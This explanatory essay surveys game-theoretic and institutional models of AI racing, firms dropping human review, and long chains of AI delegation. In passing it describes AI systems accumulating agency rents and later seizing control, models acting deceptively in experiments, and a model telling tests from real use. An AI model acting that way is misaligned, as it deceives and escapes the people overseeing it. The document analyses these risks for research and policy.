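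The same kind of pressure can affect firms that use AI. Suppose ten firms let AI systems make decisions and employ people to review them. Dropping review raises a firm's payoff by 2 but lowers every firm's payoff, including its own, by 0.5, perhaps because customers trust the whole industry less. A firm that drops review therefore gains 1.5 overall, whatever the others do. All ten drop it, and each ends up with 2 − (10 × 0.5) = −3. Each would have had 0 if they had all kept their reviewers.

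In *The AI Layoff Trap*, Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026) analyse layoffs as a game with this structure. A firm that replaces workers with AI saves on wages, but the workers have less to spend, so every firm in the sector loses sales. Let *s* be the saving on each task and *ℓ* the total loss of sales, which *N* firms share equally. If every task is equally easy to automate, firms automate everything when *s* is greater than *ℓ*/*N*, and this leaves them all worse off when *s* is less than *ℓ*.

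With a saving of 2, a total loss of 5 and ten firms, each firm again ends up at −3. With the same saving and loss but only two firms, each would bear 2.5 of the loss it caused, more than the 2 it would save, so neither would automate. With three firms, each would bear about 1.7, so all three would automate.

Every firm in this model can see exactly what automation will do to demand, but automating is still its best choice whatever the others do. A tax on profits doesn't change this, since it reduces the payoff from both options by the same proportion. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas argue that no voluntary agreement among the firms would enforce itself, although the firms in their model choose only once. They found that only a tax on automation itself fully corrects the problem. In the ten-firm example, any charge above 1.5 for dropping review would be enough to make firms keep it.

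### Ten firms over many rounds

Now suppose the ten firms choose again every quarter and can see which of them still review decisions. Each firm keeps its review until another firm drops its own, and then drops it for good. The first firm to drop review gains 1.5 that quarter and loses 3 in every later quarter.

Let *δ* be the weight a firm gives the next quarter relative to the present one. The later losses are worth 3*δ*/(1 − *δ*) today. A firm has no incentive to defect if this is at least 1.5, which is true when *δ* is at least one third. Ordinary interest rates would put *δ* close to 1, so most firms should easily meet this condition. A firm that expects to go bankrupt next quarter, or to win the whole market, might not.

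This arrangement is fragile, because one careless firm ends it for all ten. It is also only one possible equilibrium, and another is for every firm to drop review in every round. But it shows that firms can sustain oversight when they can see each other's conduct and have time to respond. If they took four quarters to notice that a rival had dropped its review, the rival would collect 1.5 four times before it lost anything, and sustaining the arrangement would require a *δ* of at least 0.76.

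In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) found a similar effect in a model of a race between two AI developers. Each firm can change its speed at any time, from a complete pause to full speed. A safety threshold, which represents the state of alignment research or how well institutions have prepared, rises at a constant rate. While the leading firm's capability is above the threshold, a disaster could occur that would permanently end both firms' profits.

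One model compares racing at full speed with pacing, in which firms that are level with each other and with the threshold advance no faster than safety does. If the risk is low, only racing is an equilibrium. If it is high, pacing is an equilibrium and racing is not. At intermediate levels of risk, both are equilibria, so two industries with the same technology and profits could behave in opposite ways because their firms expect different things of each other.

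Suppose, for example, that both firms' profits would grow by 4 percent a year if they raced and by 2 percent if they paced themselves, and that racing from the threshold on brings a constant risk of disaster. Both firms are better off pacing themselves if that risk is above about 2 percent a year. Whether they can keep pacing themselves also depends on how much either could gain by pulling ahead.

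If firms can hide new capabilities for a fixed time before deploying them, pacing becomes harder to sustain, because a firm can build a larger lead before its rival reacts. Fudenberg and Koh therefore favour transparency about internal capabilities, although the same kind of information increased the danger in *Racing to the Precipice*. The results differ mainly because Fudenberg and Koh's firms can slow down or speed up in response to what they learn, while Armstrong and colleagues' teams choose only once.

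### Restraint by one developer

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tried to estimate how much racing matters. The model takes several of its numbers from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. It covers the period from when AI can automate the work of machine-learning engineers to when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, three racing labs get through this period in 18 months, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. A common rule that served the labs' joint interests would extend the period to 69 months and reduce the risk to about 4 percent.

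Labs race in this model because each bears only part of the danger it creates and because they compete for commercial leadership. In the main calibration, removing the competition for leadership would close over 90 percent of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule. That figure partly reflects Gan's assumption that racing labs devote half their computing power to research. Gan adjusted the strength of the competition until the model produced that share, so competition had to account for whatever the other forces could not. The figure also depends on the assumed danger, and falls to 69 percent if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25 percent.

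Gan also considers what would happen if every lab immediately published all its findings about how to make AI more capable. No lab could then get ahead, and each lab's research would move all of them forward, so each would bear the full danger it added. The labs would slow to the pace of the common rule. Gan acknowledges that in practice labs publish late, keep some research private, and can't stop foreign rivals from reading what they publish.

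A single lab that slowed to this pace on its own would achieve much less, because its rivals would slow only part of the way. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, are somewhat more hopeful about one lab committing to slow down. In their model, firms divide limited resources between speed and safety. If one firm can convince the others that it will be more cautious, they slow down too, and all may be better off.

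When more firms split a fixed pool of resources, they put a larger share of it into speed. Above a critical number of firms, they race to achieve artificial general intelligence even though they expect achieving it to leave them worse off. In the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would affect a firm whether or not it joined the race, so it may as well try to win. The critical number also matters for policy, because giving each firm more resources can make development safer if there are few firms but makes it more dangerous if there are many.

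Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, show that competing firms may rush to deploy AI when being first is an advantage, but may also hold back to let their rivals do the risky experimenting.

### Selection without foresight

All these models assume that firms work out what is best for them. Replicator dynamics, in which strategies spread if they earn more than average, doesn't require this assumption. If *x* is the share of firms without review and *a* is their growth advantage over firms with review, *x* changes at the rate *a* × *x* × (1 − *x*).

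We can apply this to the ten firms by imagining a much larger market with the same total damage. When a share *x* of firms has dropped review, every firm loses 5*x*, and those without review also gain 2, so they are always 2 ahead of the others. If each unit of payoff adds 5 percentage points to a firm's quarterly growth, their growth advantage is 0.1 a quarter. The share of firms without review then rises from 1 percent to half in ln(99)/0.1, or about 46 quarters.

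The share of firms without review grows slowly at first, taking 24 quarters to reach 10 percent. It reaches 40 percent after about 42 quarters, and from then on even the firms without review do worse than every firm did at the start. Their share keeps growing because the firms that still pay reviewers do even worse. This can happen without anyone planning it or even comparing the two policies.

Armen Alchian's *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (1950) explains why one might describe real firms this way. Alchian argued that firms cannot maximise profits if they cannot foresee the results of their decisions, but that economists do not need to assume they do. Firms that happen to make a profit survive, and others imitate them. He compared firms to travellers who leave Chicago on roads chosen at random, when only one road has petrol stations. Someone who knows which road that is can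 predict where travellers will still be driving without knowing their reasons.

In *Rational Choice and Social Theory* (1994), the philosopher Debra Satz and the political scientist John Ferejohn made a related argument about rational choice theory, which explains behaviour as the pursuit of consistent preferences. They held that the theory works best where people have little room to choose, and that its explanations there depend on people's constraints rather than their psychology. A firm in a competitive market, for example, must pursue profit to survive, whatever else its managers care about. Satz and Ferejohn therefore thought the theory explains such firms better than consumers, and political parties better than voters.

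This answers one of the critics' complaints, because game theory can describe a population that behaves as if its members were maximizers even if none of them is. But the argument depends on strong competition. A monopolist, or a firm with very patient investors, could pay for reviewers for years, and predicting its behavior would then require knowing what its managers believe. The speed of the process also depends heavily on the growth advantage of firms without review. Christiano thought that looking after people would cost a firm rather little, which would make this advantage small. If it were 0.01 a quarter instead of 0.1, firms without review would need 115 years to reach half the population.

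### Evolutionary races

The computer scientist The Anh Han and colleagues have used similar methods to study AI races. In *To regulate or not*, Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019) work out when safe development is best for the group and, separately, when evolution selects it. Where both conditions hold, safe development spreads without intervention. The case for regulation is strongest where safe development is best for the group but evolution selects against it.

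In a successor model, the level of risk can produce such a conflict. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), two companies choose between safe and unsafe development in each round. Unsafe development pays more and moves a company 1.5 steps forward instead of one. The race lasts nine rounds on average, and the company in front at the end wins 100, or the two split it if they are level. But a winner may suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of this rises with the fraction of rounds in which it chose unsafe development, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the version of the game.

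Two companies that are always safe can expect 59 each. Two that are always unsafe would get 68 each if there were no setbacks, but only about 61, 27 or 7 under the model's three levels of risk. The model also includes two strategies that copy the opponent's last move, one starting safe and the other unsafe. Companies tend to imitate whichever strategy does better, and occasionally switch at random.

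When the maximum risk is 10 percent, the most successful strategy in the model is to be unsafe throughout, and companies have no reason to regret it. At 90 percent, it is to start safe and then copy the other company. At 60 percent, it is to start unsafe and then copy, so two companies that both do this are always unsafe. They get 27 each when they could have had 59. In this game, an intermediate risk is high enough to make racing a mistake but too low to deter it. The model includes only the harm to the company that takes the risk.

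Fernández Domingos and Han also had 338 people play the game in pairs. They had predicted that people would be more careful when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60, but found no significant difference. People's attitudes to risk did not predict their choices either. In a later, exploratory analysis, people were more likely to choose unsafe development if their opponent had just done so, and those who were behind tended to choose it more than those who were ahead. This fits the idea that cutting corners spreads between rivals, though the analysis cannot show that one player's choice caused the other's. The evolutionary model matched people's behaviour best when imitation depended only weakly on success and random switching was common, so real players behaved much less systematically than those in the theory.

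### Competition between groups

In these models, individual companies compete with one another. In *Group Selection as a Safeguard Against AI Substitution*, Zhong, Eisenmann and colleagues (2026) used a model of creative work and found that the result can change if groups compete as well. Some people in the model use AI as a complement, asking for suggestions but doing most of the work themselves, while others use it as a substitute and let it produce most of the result.

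In each generation, people try to learn from the most skilled person they can find. Using AI as a substitute reduces their errors the most, so it raises the average result. It also makes everyone's work more alike, which leaves fewer exceptional results for the next generation to learn from. In one comparison, a population that began adopting AI as a substitute did better at first, but one that adopted it as a complement moved ahead after 18 generations.

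In a single mixed population, replicator dynamics nevertheless leads everyone to use AI as a substitute, because those who do so always have an advantage over their neighbours, while the loss of variety affects everybody. Zhong and colleagues then divided 1,000 simulated people into three groups. When 85 percent of encounters took place within a group, the groups that kept more variety eventually pulled ahead, others copied them, and using AI as a complement became the dominant strategy. With different settings, this happened reliably only when more than about 90 percent of encounters took place within a group. The model concerns creative skill, not oversight, and Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that it has little empirical support.

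The same reasoning could apply to human review. Suppose several countries each have an industry like the ten firms, and firms mostly imitate others in their own country. Each firm gets −3 if every firm in its country has dropped review, and 0 if every firm has kept it. Within a country, firms without review always do better than firms with it. But countries with review do better than countries without it, so review might spread between countries faster than it disappears within them.

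How competition between countries affects oversight depends on who is harmed when review is dropped. If only borrowers were harmed, industries without review would be more profitable, and competition between countries would make oversight disappear faster. Bostrom feared something similar, that countries protecting their less productive minds would fall behind. Restraint weakens the group that practises it in his scenario but strengthens it in Zhong and colleagues' model, so stronger boundaries between groups help only in the model.

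### Fixed payoffs, strategies and players

The example assumes that only market shares change over 46 quarters. Dropping review is worth 2 to a firm in the first quarter, and after more than eleven years it is still worth 2. In reality, experienced reviewers would retire, and if firms trained fewer replacements, review would become more expensive. If the growth advantage doubled once 10 percent of firms had dropped review, half of all firms would have dropped it after about 35 quarters instead of 46. A scandal could have the opposite effect by making customers insist on human review. A modeller can include either change, but has to decide in advance what it will be and when it will happen.

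The set of strategies is fixed too. Under replicator dynamics, firms never adopt a strategy that none of them used at the start. If no firm begins by using one AI to check another, for example, none ever will. The random switching in Fernández Domingos and Han's model does not solve this, because firms can switch only among the same four strategies.

Most of the models also fix who the players are. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas allow new firms to enter and find that this doesn't remove the problem, but the newcomers are the same kind of firm as the others, and nobody founds a regulator or a trade union during the game. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) criticizes existing models of AI development and regulation more broadly, for mostly assuming that the winner takes everything and neglecting the social context. It points out that competing labs could also set up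 shared safety benchmarks or agree to distribute extraordinary profits more widely.

Finally, each of the ten firms in the model either has human review or does not. A real firm might keep all its reviewers but gradually cut the time they spend on each decision from ten minutes to ten seconds. The model would still count that firm as having human review.

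## Models of authority passed down long chains of delegation

Reviewers who spend ten seconds on a loan can still report that they checked it, and the firm's owners may have no easy way to find out. Economists call this a principal-agent problem. A principal (here, the owner) gives a task to an agent (which could be an employee or an AI system) whose interests or knowledge differ from the principal's.

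The agent may have hidden information, as when a seller knows that a used car is faulty and the buyer does not. The agent may also take hidden action, as the hurried reviewers do. Monitoring can reduce both problems, but it takes time and money, and a principal who checked everything might as well do the work alone. Agency loss is what the principal loses because the agent's interests or knowledge differ from the principal's.

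*Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar, 2026) illustrates hidden action with a gold mine. A miner who works hard has a two-in-three chance of finding $2,000 worth of gold, and one who shirks has a one-in-three chance. Otherwise the mine yields $500. Average revenue is therefore $1,500 with hard work and $1,000 without it. The owner sees the gold but not the effort, so a miner on a fixed wage has no reason to work hard.

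Suppose hard work costs the miner the equivalent of $10. An owner who could see it would pay $10 for it and keep $1,490. An owner who can't see it has to offer a bonus of at least $30 for finding gold, because hard work raises the miner's chance of finding it by only a third. The bonus costs the owner $20 on average, which is $10 more than the effort costs the miner. Economists call this extra $10 an agency rent. The bonus cuts the agency loss from $490 to $10, but it can't remove the loss completely unless the miner pays something for the job.

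Rauba and colleagues write that an AI system supervising other AI systems faces the same difficulty. Each subordinate works from material the supervisor never sees, has parameters that are hard to interpret, and may not reveal the reasoning behind its answer. Kolt's *Governing AI Agents* (2026) combines the economic theory with the common law of agency to analyse AI agents.

### Would smarter agents be worse?

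In 2019 Christiano published a story about gradual failure in which machine learning makes it much easier to pursue goals that people can measure quickly, such as profits or a fall in complaints to the police. As AI systems get better at this, the measures drift away from what people want. Systems that seek influence may also become established and could eventually take control quite suddenly.

In *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, the economist Robin Hanson objects that economists have studied agency failures for decades and found nothing like gradual AI failure. People who delegate twice as much might lose about twice as much to their agents, but they would also gain twice as much. The literature identifies many things that make delegation harder, including hidden actions, noisy results and agents who can easily coordinate, but intelligence is not among them. Most models already assume perfectly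 rational agents, yet the rents those agents earn are modest. Hanson doubts that a twelve-year-old monarch would do worse with cleverer ministers.

Carlier and Davidson (2020), in *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?*, asked Christiano whether the story required enormous rents. Christiano said it did not. AI systems could earn ordinary rents, accumulate them, and later use them against people's interests. If an employee spends a bonus on a gun and shoots the employer, the shooting is terrible, but it is not an agency rent. The theory measures how much agents can extract but does not cover what they do with it.

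Carlier and Davidson also doubted that the existing models would transfer to AI, because results depend heavily on each model's details and most models assume that the principal knows every action the agent could take. They searched for models in which the principal reasons less well than the agent, and found two. In the comments, Hanson replied that any theory can be criticised for its assumptions, and that anyone who thought AI was different should build a model that shows it.

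Another assumption is that courts will enforce contracts. Stuart Armstrong argued in *And the AI would have got away with it too, if...* that Hanson relied on institutions strong enough to stop AI agents from abusing their power. Carlier and Davidson thought people would soon stop using AIs they could not hold to a contract. One reader found this debatable. It is least convincing in a gradual failure, because people may depend on the systems before they discover that enforcement has stopped working.

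Hanson is right that nobody had shown agency problems to be worse with smarter agents. But Christiano's story requires only modest agency rents that add up, so the principal-agent literature neither supports nor undermines it. The size of these rents is also unclear. Harder tasks and weaker monitoring would raise them, while competition among AIs, which are easy to copy, would lower them. An AI that its owner switches off after each task may have no way to save its rents.

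### From one handover to many

The dispute was about a single principal and its agents, but in a delegation cascade each agent becomes the principal of the next. If each handover preserves the original person's intent with probability 0.95, and errors at different handovers are independent, then ten handovers preserve it with probability 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.60, and twenty with probability about 0.36.

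This can happen even if every agent is loyal. The economist Oliver Williamson built a similar loss into a model of companies in *Hierarchical Control and Optimum Firm Size* (1967). According to Mookherjee's *Incentives in Hierarchies* (2009), Williamson drew on experiments in which people passed information along a line. Information disappeared even though each person felt sure they had passed on everything important.

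In Williamson's model, each layer of management wastes a fixed share of the firm's output. If every manager supervises ten people and each layer wastes 5 percent, 1,000 production workers produce as much as 857 would without the waste, and a million produce as much as 735,000. The second firm is a thousand times larger but has only three more layers. A person could therefore direct a million AI agents through six handovers, and each instruction would have a 74 percent chance of arriving intact. Long chains threaten the original intent more than large numbers of agents do, at least while each supervisor can cope with ten subordinates. Williamson also considered a version in which control weakens as managers supervise more people.

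Jeffrey Pressman and Aaron Wildavsky applied the same arithmetic to public policy. They modelled a government programme as a series of approvals and multiplied the probabilities. Alexander (1989) points out in *Improbable Implementation* that this makes it surprising that any federal programme succeeds. Since some do, the model must be wrong somewhere, possibly in assuming that the steps are independent.

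### Shared errors and repairs

Suppose all ten agents are copies of one model, and every copy misreads the same 5 percent of instructions. If the first copy reads an instruction correctly, so do the other nine, and the chain works with probability 0.95. Shared errors therefore make the chain more reliable than independent errors would. But if a thousand firms give the same instruction to such chains, either all of them succeed or all of them fail, whereas about 600 would succeed if the errors were independent.

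Shared errors do the most damage when they affect checkers. If three checkers each miss 5 percent of mistakes independently, all three will miss the same mistake about once in 8,000 times, but three copies with the same blind spot will all miss it once in 20. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) warn in *Intelligent AI Delegation* that reliance on a few underlying models could cause failures to cascade, but they don't measure how often copies fail together.

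Good checks can repair much of the loss. If a checker finds and corrects 80 percent of errors after each handover, ten handovers preserve the intent with probability 0.90 instead of 0.60. A single check at the end does slightly better, at 0.92, if it catches 80 percent of the failed tasks and someone then redoes them correctly. The final checker has to know what the person originally wanted. A checker who sees only the last agent's instructions will approve work that follows them, even if those instructions no longer match the person's intent.

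Real organisations seem to pass some kinds of control down better than others. *Transmission Control Through Organizational Hierarchy*, which used data on 215 departments, found that control over results passed through three levels with relatively little loss, while control over how people behaved showed almost no consistency from one level to the next. This is encouraging for checks on results, but it also fits Christiano's story. A long chain might accurately pass down a measurable target, such as the number of loans approved, but lose the reasons for it.

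It also matters whether agents know when somebody is checking. Calvo and Wellisz (1978) showed that the height of a hierarchy may limit the size of the firm if workers can tell when a supervisor is watching, but need not if they can't. AI developers face the same problem when a model can tell a test from real use.

### Accountability in *Intelligent AI Delegation*

Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind define delegation as transferring authority and responsibility as well as splitting up a task. They worry about what management theorists call a zone of indifference, the range of instructions that a subordinate carries out without thinking. If every agent in a chain accepts any request that breaks no explicit rule, a slightly wrong instruction can pass through many agents before anyone questions it.

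Under one proposal, each agent answers for the agents it hires. If A delegates to B, and B delegates part of the work to C, A has no contract with C. B therefore checks C's work and sends A a signed report on it. A checks B's own work and whether B checked C properly. If C's mistake harms A, A can claim against B, which can then claim against C. B should also give C only the permissions C needs for its part of the task.

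Nobody can expect a user to audit the tenth agent in a long chain of delegation. Tomašev and colleagues suggest "liability firebreaks", points fixed in advance at which an agent must either accept full liability for everything that happens further down the chain or stop and ask the user for new authority.

If a chain of twenty handovers returns to the user after every fifth one, and the user corrects any misunderstanding each time, only errors in the last five handovers survive. This raises the chance of preserving the original intent from 0.36 to 0.77. An agent that accepts liability, by contrast, promises compensation. The user may get money back but still can't follow how the agents are using the authority, so the cascade continues. The promise is also worthless unless somebody has set aside the money, so the proposal includes deposits that agents forfeit if they fail.

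Returning to the person also has a drawback, because people who receive too many requests start approving them automatically. A firm that ran 1,000 of these chains a day would need 3,000 human decisions a day. To limit these requests, Tomašev and colleagues want systems to interrupt people mainly when the stakes or the uncertainty are high. They also expect people to lose the skill to judge work they no longer do, and suggest giving them some tasks that an AI could have done. They call for compulsory minimum checks on some kinds of task, because agents in a competitive market could win customers by skipping expensive checks. The framework is an untested proposal.

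Sun (2026), in *Safe Bilevel Delegation (SBD)*, divides responsibility by formula instead. An agent's share is the fraction of authority that reached it, multiplied by the fraction it kept. If a user and each agent except the last in a chain of ten pass on 90 percent of their authority, the first agent bears 9 percent of the responsibility and the last bears about 35 percent. The agents' shares add up to 90 percent, so the user must bear the other tenth, although Sun states that the agents' shares always add up to one. Under this formula the user has ten agents to pursue, most of them for small shares, whereas under the DeepMind proposal the user can hold the first agent responsible for everything.

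### The delegation-verification dilemma

People who delegate to a single AI also decide how much of its work to check. *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (Hila, 2026) describes five strategies, ranging from using AI answers as prompts for one's own reasoning to accepting them with little or no scrutiny. Users switch between strategies depending on how much they trust the system, how many errors they notice and how much effort checking takes. An AI can sound competent when it is wrong, so someone who wants to save time may get used to accepting its answers and discover the errors late.

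Hila then treats the choice between careful and uncritical use as a Prisoner's Dilemma, with uncritical use as defection. Mutual delegation follows from the payoffs of that game, but Hila assumes the payoffs and does not derive them from the five strategies or measure them. Hila also does not specify the functions that are supposed to turn individual habits into a collective outcome.

The last step is "sociotechnical lock-in", in which people keep delegating although the results get worse, because stopping would put them at a disadvantage. Hila writes the benefit of delegating as *P*/*C* + *rn*, where *P* is the quality of the results, *C* is the effort, *n* is the number of people who delegate and *r* is the gain from working the same way as others. Hila also assumes that quality falls as *n* rises, at least beyond some threshold, and argues for lock-in without deriving or simulating it.

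A numerical example shows what lock-in would require. Suppose that *P*/*C* for those who delegate falls steadily from 0.9 when nobody else delegates to 0.6 when everyone does, while for those who check it is always 0.7. Suppose also that each person gains 0.5 times the share of people who work the same way. If everyone checks, each person gets 1.2, and a lone delegator would get only 0.9. If everyone delegates, each gets 1.1, and a lone checker would get 0.7. Both situations are stable, and the tipping point is at about 43 percent delegating.

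That is lock-in, but it resembles a Stag Hunt rather than a Prisoner's Dilemma, because the best choice depends on what others do. If an employer or profession got enough people to check at the same time, they would keep checking without further intervention. Hila proposes both discussion among users and rules set by institutions, and thinks a lasting minority of careful users could prevent complete lock-in. Discussion alone is much more likely to work with the payoffs in this example than with Hila's.

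### Conflicting interests and lost information

One sign that a cascade is not a game is that it would still happen if everyone in the chain wanted the same thing. Williamson's losses would still happen, because the people in the experiments were not trying to mislead anyone, and a better bonus would not have helped them notice what they had left out. Mookherjee reports that economists have tried to derive such losses from incentives and have not fully succeeded.

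Standard principal-agent theory has trouble explaining why long chains exist. A result called the revelation principle implies that a principal could do just as well by having everyone report to it directly and then issuing all the orders itself. Real principals delegate because they can't read all the reports, and most incentive models leave out that limit on attention.

Interests can conflict over how long the chain should be and how much to spend on checks. Two loan firms could each run ten loyal AI agents in a row and lose the original intent 40 percent of the time. A final check could cut this to 8 percent, but if it costs more than the firm gains and mostly benefits borrowers or the wider industry, each firm has the same reason to skip it as it had to drop its reviewers. A cascade can therefore be both a loss of information within each firm and a social dilemma between them.

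If the agents have goals of their own, each handover is also a game. Rauba and colleagues take this possibility seriously, while Tomašev and colleagues think most present-day agents arguably have no hidden agenda, although some models behaved deceptively in controlled experiments. Either way, modelling the whole chain as a game requires a list of players, which grows whenever an agent hires or creates another.

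## Models in which institutions, players and goals change

The strongest form of the reply covers more than a growing list of players. A game fixes its players, options and preferences in advance, and structural failure may change all three. Firms merge, split and create AI agents. New technology gives them options that the game left out. People who have never dealt with a human reviewer may stop wanting one. If all three change, a game can describe any one moment of the decline but not how one moment leads to the next.

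Chai (2026), in *Alignment as Institutional Design*, states the premise that the number of players "is a precondition of play". Chai uses it to support a design proposal, not to criticise game theory. The proposal is to build AI systems out of modules that compete for computing resources, and Chai argues that a person must choose the number of modules because competition among them cannot reveal it. That is reasonable for a machine with a designer, but in an economy the number of firms depends partly on how earlier firms competed.

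### What political scientists mean by drift

*Privatizing Risk without Privatizing the Welfare State* (Hacker, 2004) examines how American social programmes drifted from the 1970s onwards, changing in effect while their structure stayed much the same. Most survived attempts to cut them but protected people against a shrinking share of the risks they faced. For example, the share of low-paid workers with health insurance through their employers fell sharply, and public programmes made up for only part of the loss.

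Hacker argues that much of this drift is deliberate, although it can look accidental because it usually starts with a change in society that lawmakers do not control. Opponents of a popular programme do not need the votes to abolish it if they can stop others from updating it. When they defeated health care reform in the early 1990s, the law stayed the same, so a scholar who counted only changes in the law would have recorded nothing.

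The same thing could happen to human review. A law that requires a person to approve every loan hardly protects borrowers if reviewers spend ten seconds on each one, even though lenders are still obeying it.

Blocking an update is easy to model as a game. Suppose any change to this law needs the consent of two parties, one close to lenders and the other to borrowers. At first, the lenders' party wants to allow one-minute reviews, but the borrowers' party refuses. Some years later, software has cut reviews to ten seconds anyway. Now the borrowers' party wants to require ten minutes, and the lenders' party refuses. Both parties have the same goals and veto as before, but leaving the law unchanged now has a different effect, which a modeller can include.

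The consequences of drift are harder to include in the game. Galvin and Hacker, who examined drift in labour law, health care, welfare and disability insurance, argue that it creates new incentives, interests and alliances. For example, borrowers who had nothing to do with each other might organise after a wave of ten-second refusals, but the two-party game doesn't include such a group.

Drift is one of several patterns of slow change in the typology that Streeck and Thelen set out in *Beyond Continuity* (2005). Others include layering, in which people add new rules on top of old ones, and conversion, in which they turn old rules to new purposes. The British House of Lords is a common example of gradual change. Mahoney and Thelen, in *Explaining Institutional Change*, describe how this chamber of hereditary aristocrats survived the arrival of democracy and became a defender of civil liberties.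 Parliament changed the chamber's powers and membership several times in the process, so this was not drift in Hacker's sense.

Mahoney and Thelen complain that most scholars attribute institutional change to outside shocks and overlook causes that build up within institutions. Game theory seems especially open to this complaint because in a Nash equilibrium no player can gain by acting differently alone, so it is hard to see why an institution in equilibrium would change unless something disturbed it. Hall and Thelen explain institutional change while keeping the equilibrium view, but an economist and a political scientist gave the most direct answer in joint work.

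### Conditions that players take as fixed

In *A Theory of Endogenous Institutional Change*, Greif and Laitin (2004) add a third category to the usual division between parameters, which the modeller fixes, and variables, which the players' choices determine. This category, the quasi-parameter, is a condition that the players take as fixed but that their own conduct slowly alters. A modeller can treat it as a parameter in the short run, but it is a variable in the long run.

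Small changes in a quasi-parameter do not immediately change what people do. People may not notice the changes, because following a familiar rule takes little attention. Even those who notice may carry on, since they expect everyone else to follow the old rule and have no agreed alternative. The institution therefore looks stable while the conditions that support it improve or decay. Greif and Laitin call an institution self-reinforcing if its side effects widen the range of conditions under which people would keep following its rules, and self-undermining if they narrow that range.

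An institution can become more secure while serving people less well. Social security is one of Greif and Laitin's examples. A successful pension system helps people live longer and gives them less reason to have children, so fewer workers support each pensioner, who can expect less from the system. But the system also gains support because the share of older voters rises.

Their main example of self-undermining is medieval Genoa, whose leading clans founded a common government around 1096. Each clan expected the others to seize the city if they could, and each was strong enough to deter them. Trade flourished under this arrangement, which made the city more valuable to seize. The clans fortified their neighbourhoods, recruited followers and taught their members to avenge insults. From 1154 the Holy Roman Emperor, Frederick Barbarossa, threatened northern Italy, which gave the clans good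 reason to keep the peace. In 1164 civil wars in Germany drew him away. The outside threat to Genoa was then no greater than before 1154, when the clans had also kept the peace, but this time they fell into a long civil war.

Venice had a similar history of clan fighting but developed rules that divided the profits of political cooperation fairly among all the important clans and made it very hard for any clan to control an election. Venetians chose the doge, the city's head, by drawing a committee of thirty by lot and then going through nine more rounds of lots and delegation. A clan had little to gain by arming itself, so the clans grew weaker over time and the rules became easier to keep.

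### A rule that works until it fails

A small example shows how oversight, as an institution of the Genoese kind, might fail. In each period, a firm gains 2 by breaking a rule and pays a fine of 10 if reviewers catch it. Firms obey as long as the expected fine is larger than the gain, which requires a chance of detection above 0.2. The chance starts at 0.5. Because firms obey, reviewers have nothing to catch and lose practice, so the chance of detection falls by 5 percent of its current value each period. After *t* periods, it is 0.5 × 0.95^*t*.

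| Period | Chance of detection | Expected fine | Do firms obey? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (start) | 0.500 | 5.00 | Yes |
| 5 | 0.387 | 3.87 | Yes |
| 10 | 0.299 | 2.99 | Yes |
| 17 | 0.209 | 2.09 | Yes |
| 18 | 0.199 | 1.99 | No |

Compliance looks perfect for 17 periods and fails in the 18th, though nothing unusual happens in that period. An inspector who counted violations would probably look for the cause there.

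The expected fine also measures how big a shock the rule can survive. At the start, firms would still obey if the gain from breaking the rule rose from 2 to 4.9. By the 17th period, a rise to 2.1 would end compliance. Greif and Laitin found the same kind of fragility in Genoa, where an absence of outside threats was harmless before 1154 but disastrous after 1164.

In this example, doubling the fine to 20 would only postpone the failure to the 32nd period. Planting fake violations for reviewers to find might work better, because it would keep them in practice. It would also reveal the problem early. By the seventh period, eleven periods before any real firm broke the rule, reviewers would catch about 35 percent of planted violations instead of 50 percent.

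What happens after the failure depends on whether the reviewers can recover their skill. Suppose that the chance of detection rises by 5 percent in each period in which firms break the rule, because reviewers have real cases again. The chance is then back at 0.209 in the 19th period, so firms obey, but they break the rule again in the 20th. From then on they break it roughly every other period. But if the experienced reviewers have retired and nobody is left to train new ones, the violations continue.

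France had the second kind of problem. Greif and Laitin cite a study of how the French state sidelined local business associations when it took control of economic development, and the associations withered. In the 1980s the left wanted to revive small and medium-sized firms from the bottom up, but the state no longer had any associations to work with.

Sahoo (2026), in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, models a decline that people cannot reverse. Institutions bypass human judgment because it is slow, and people's ability to judge weakens through disuse. Once that ability falls below a certain threshold, rebuilding it costs more than institutions are willing to spend. In Sahoo's simulations, people reach this threshold within 15 to 20 years. Procedures for contesting AI decisions, combined with guaranteed attention to high-impact problems, delay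 it to between 25 and 35 years but do not prevent it. Like the larger fine, these measures do not address the decay itself. Sahoo therefore prefers measures that directly maintain people's abilities, such as protected budgets for long-term work and some decisions that people must make for themselves.

The dates come from simulation and are not forecasts based on measurements of real institutions. Sahoo's model is a set of linked equations for how quantities such as human ability change over time, not a game. The detection example has one such equation and adds a choice for the firms. Because of that choice, violations arrive all at once even though the ability to catch them declines smoothly.

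### When players see the change coming

Foresight would make no difference to the firms in the detection example, because each compares only this period's gain with this period's expected fine. It matters a great deal when people cooperate for future rewards. Greif and Laitin consider a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma in which every round of mutual cooperation slightly lowers the reward for cooperating in the next. If both players know this, cooperation never starts. They can see that it must eventually end, so neither has a reason to cooperate in the final round of cooperation, then in the round before that, and so on back to the first. If neither player knows, they cooperate until they notice that it is no longer worthwhile.

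Sometimes only one side knows about a change, and it may have little reason to tell the other. For example, an AI company might see from its records that customers were losing the skill to check its product. Telling customers would help them but could reduce the company's sales.

In other cases, foresight protects an institution. *Institutional Change and Institutional Persistence*, by Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin, describes a game between groups that care about future as well as present policies and know that today's institutions will determine who chooses tomorrow's. An institution can survive because the people able to change it fear what would follow. They had published a similar model of constitutions in 2012.

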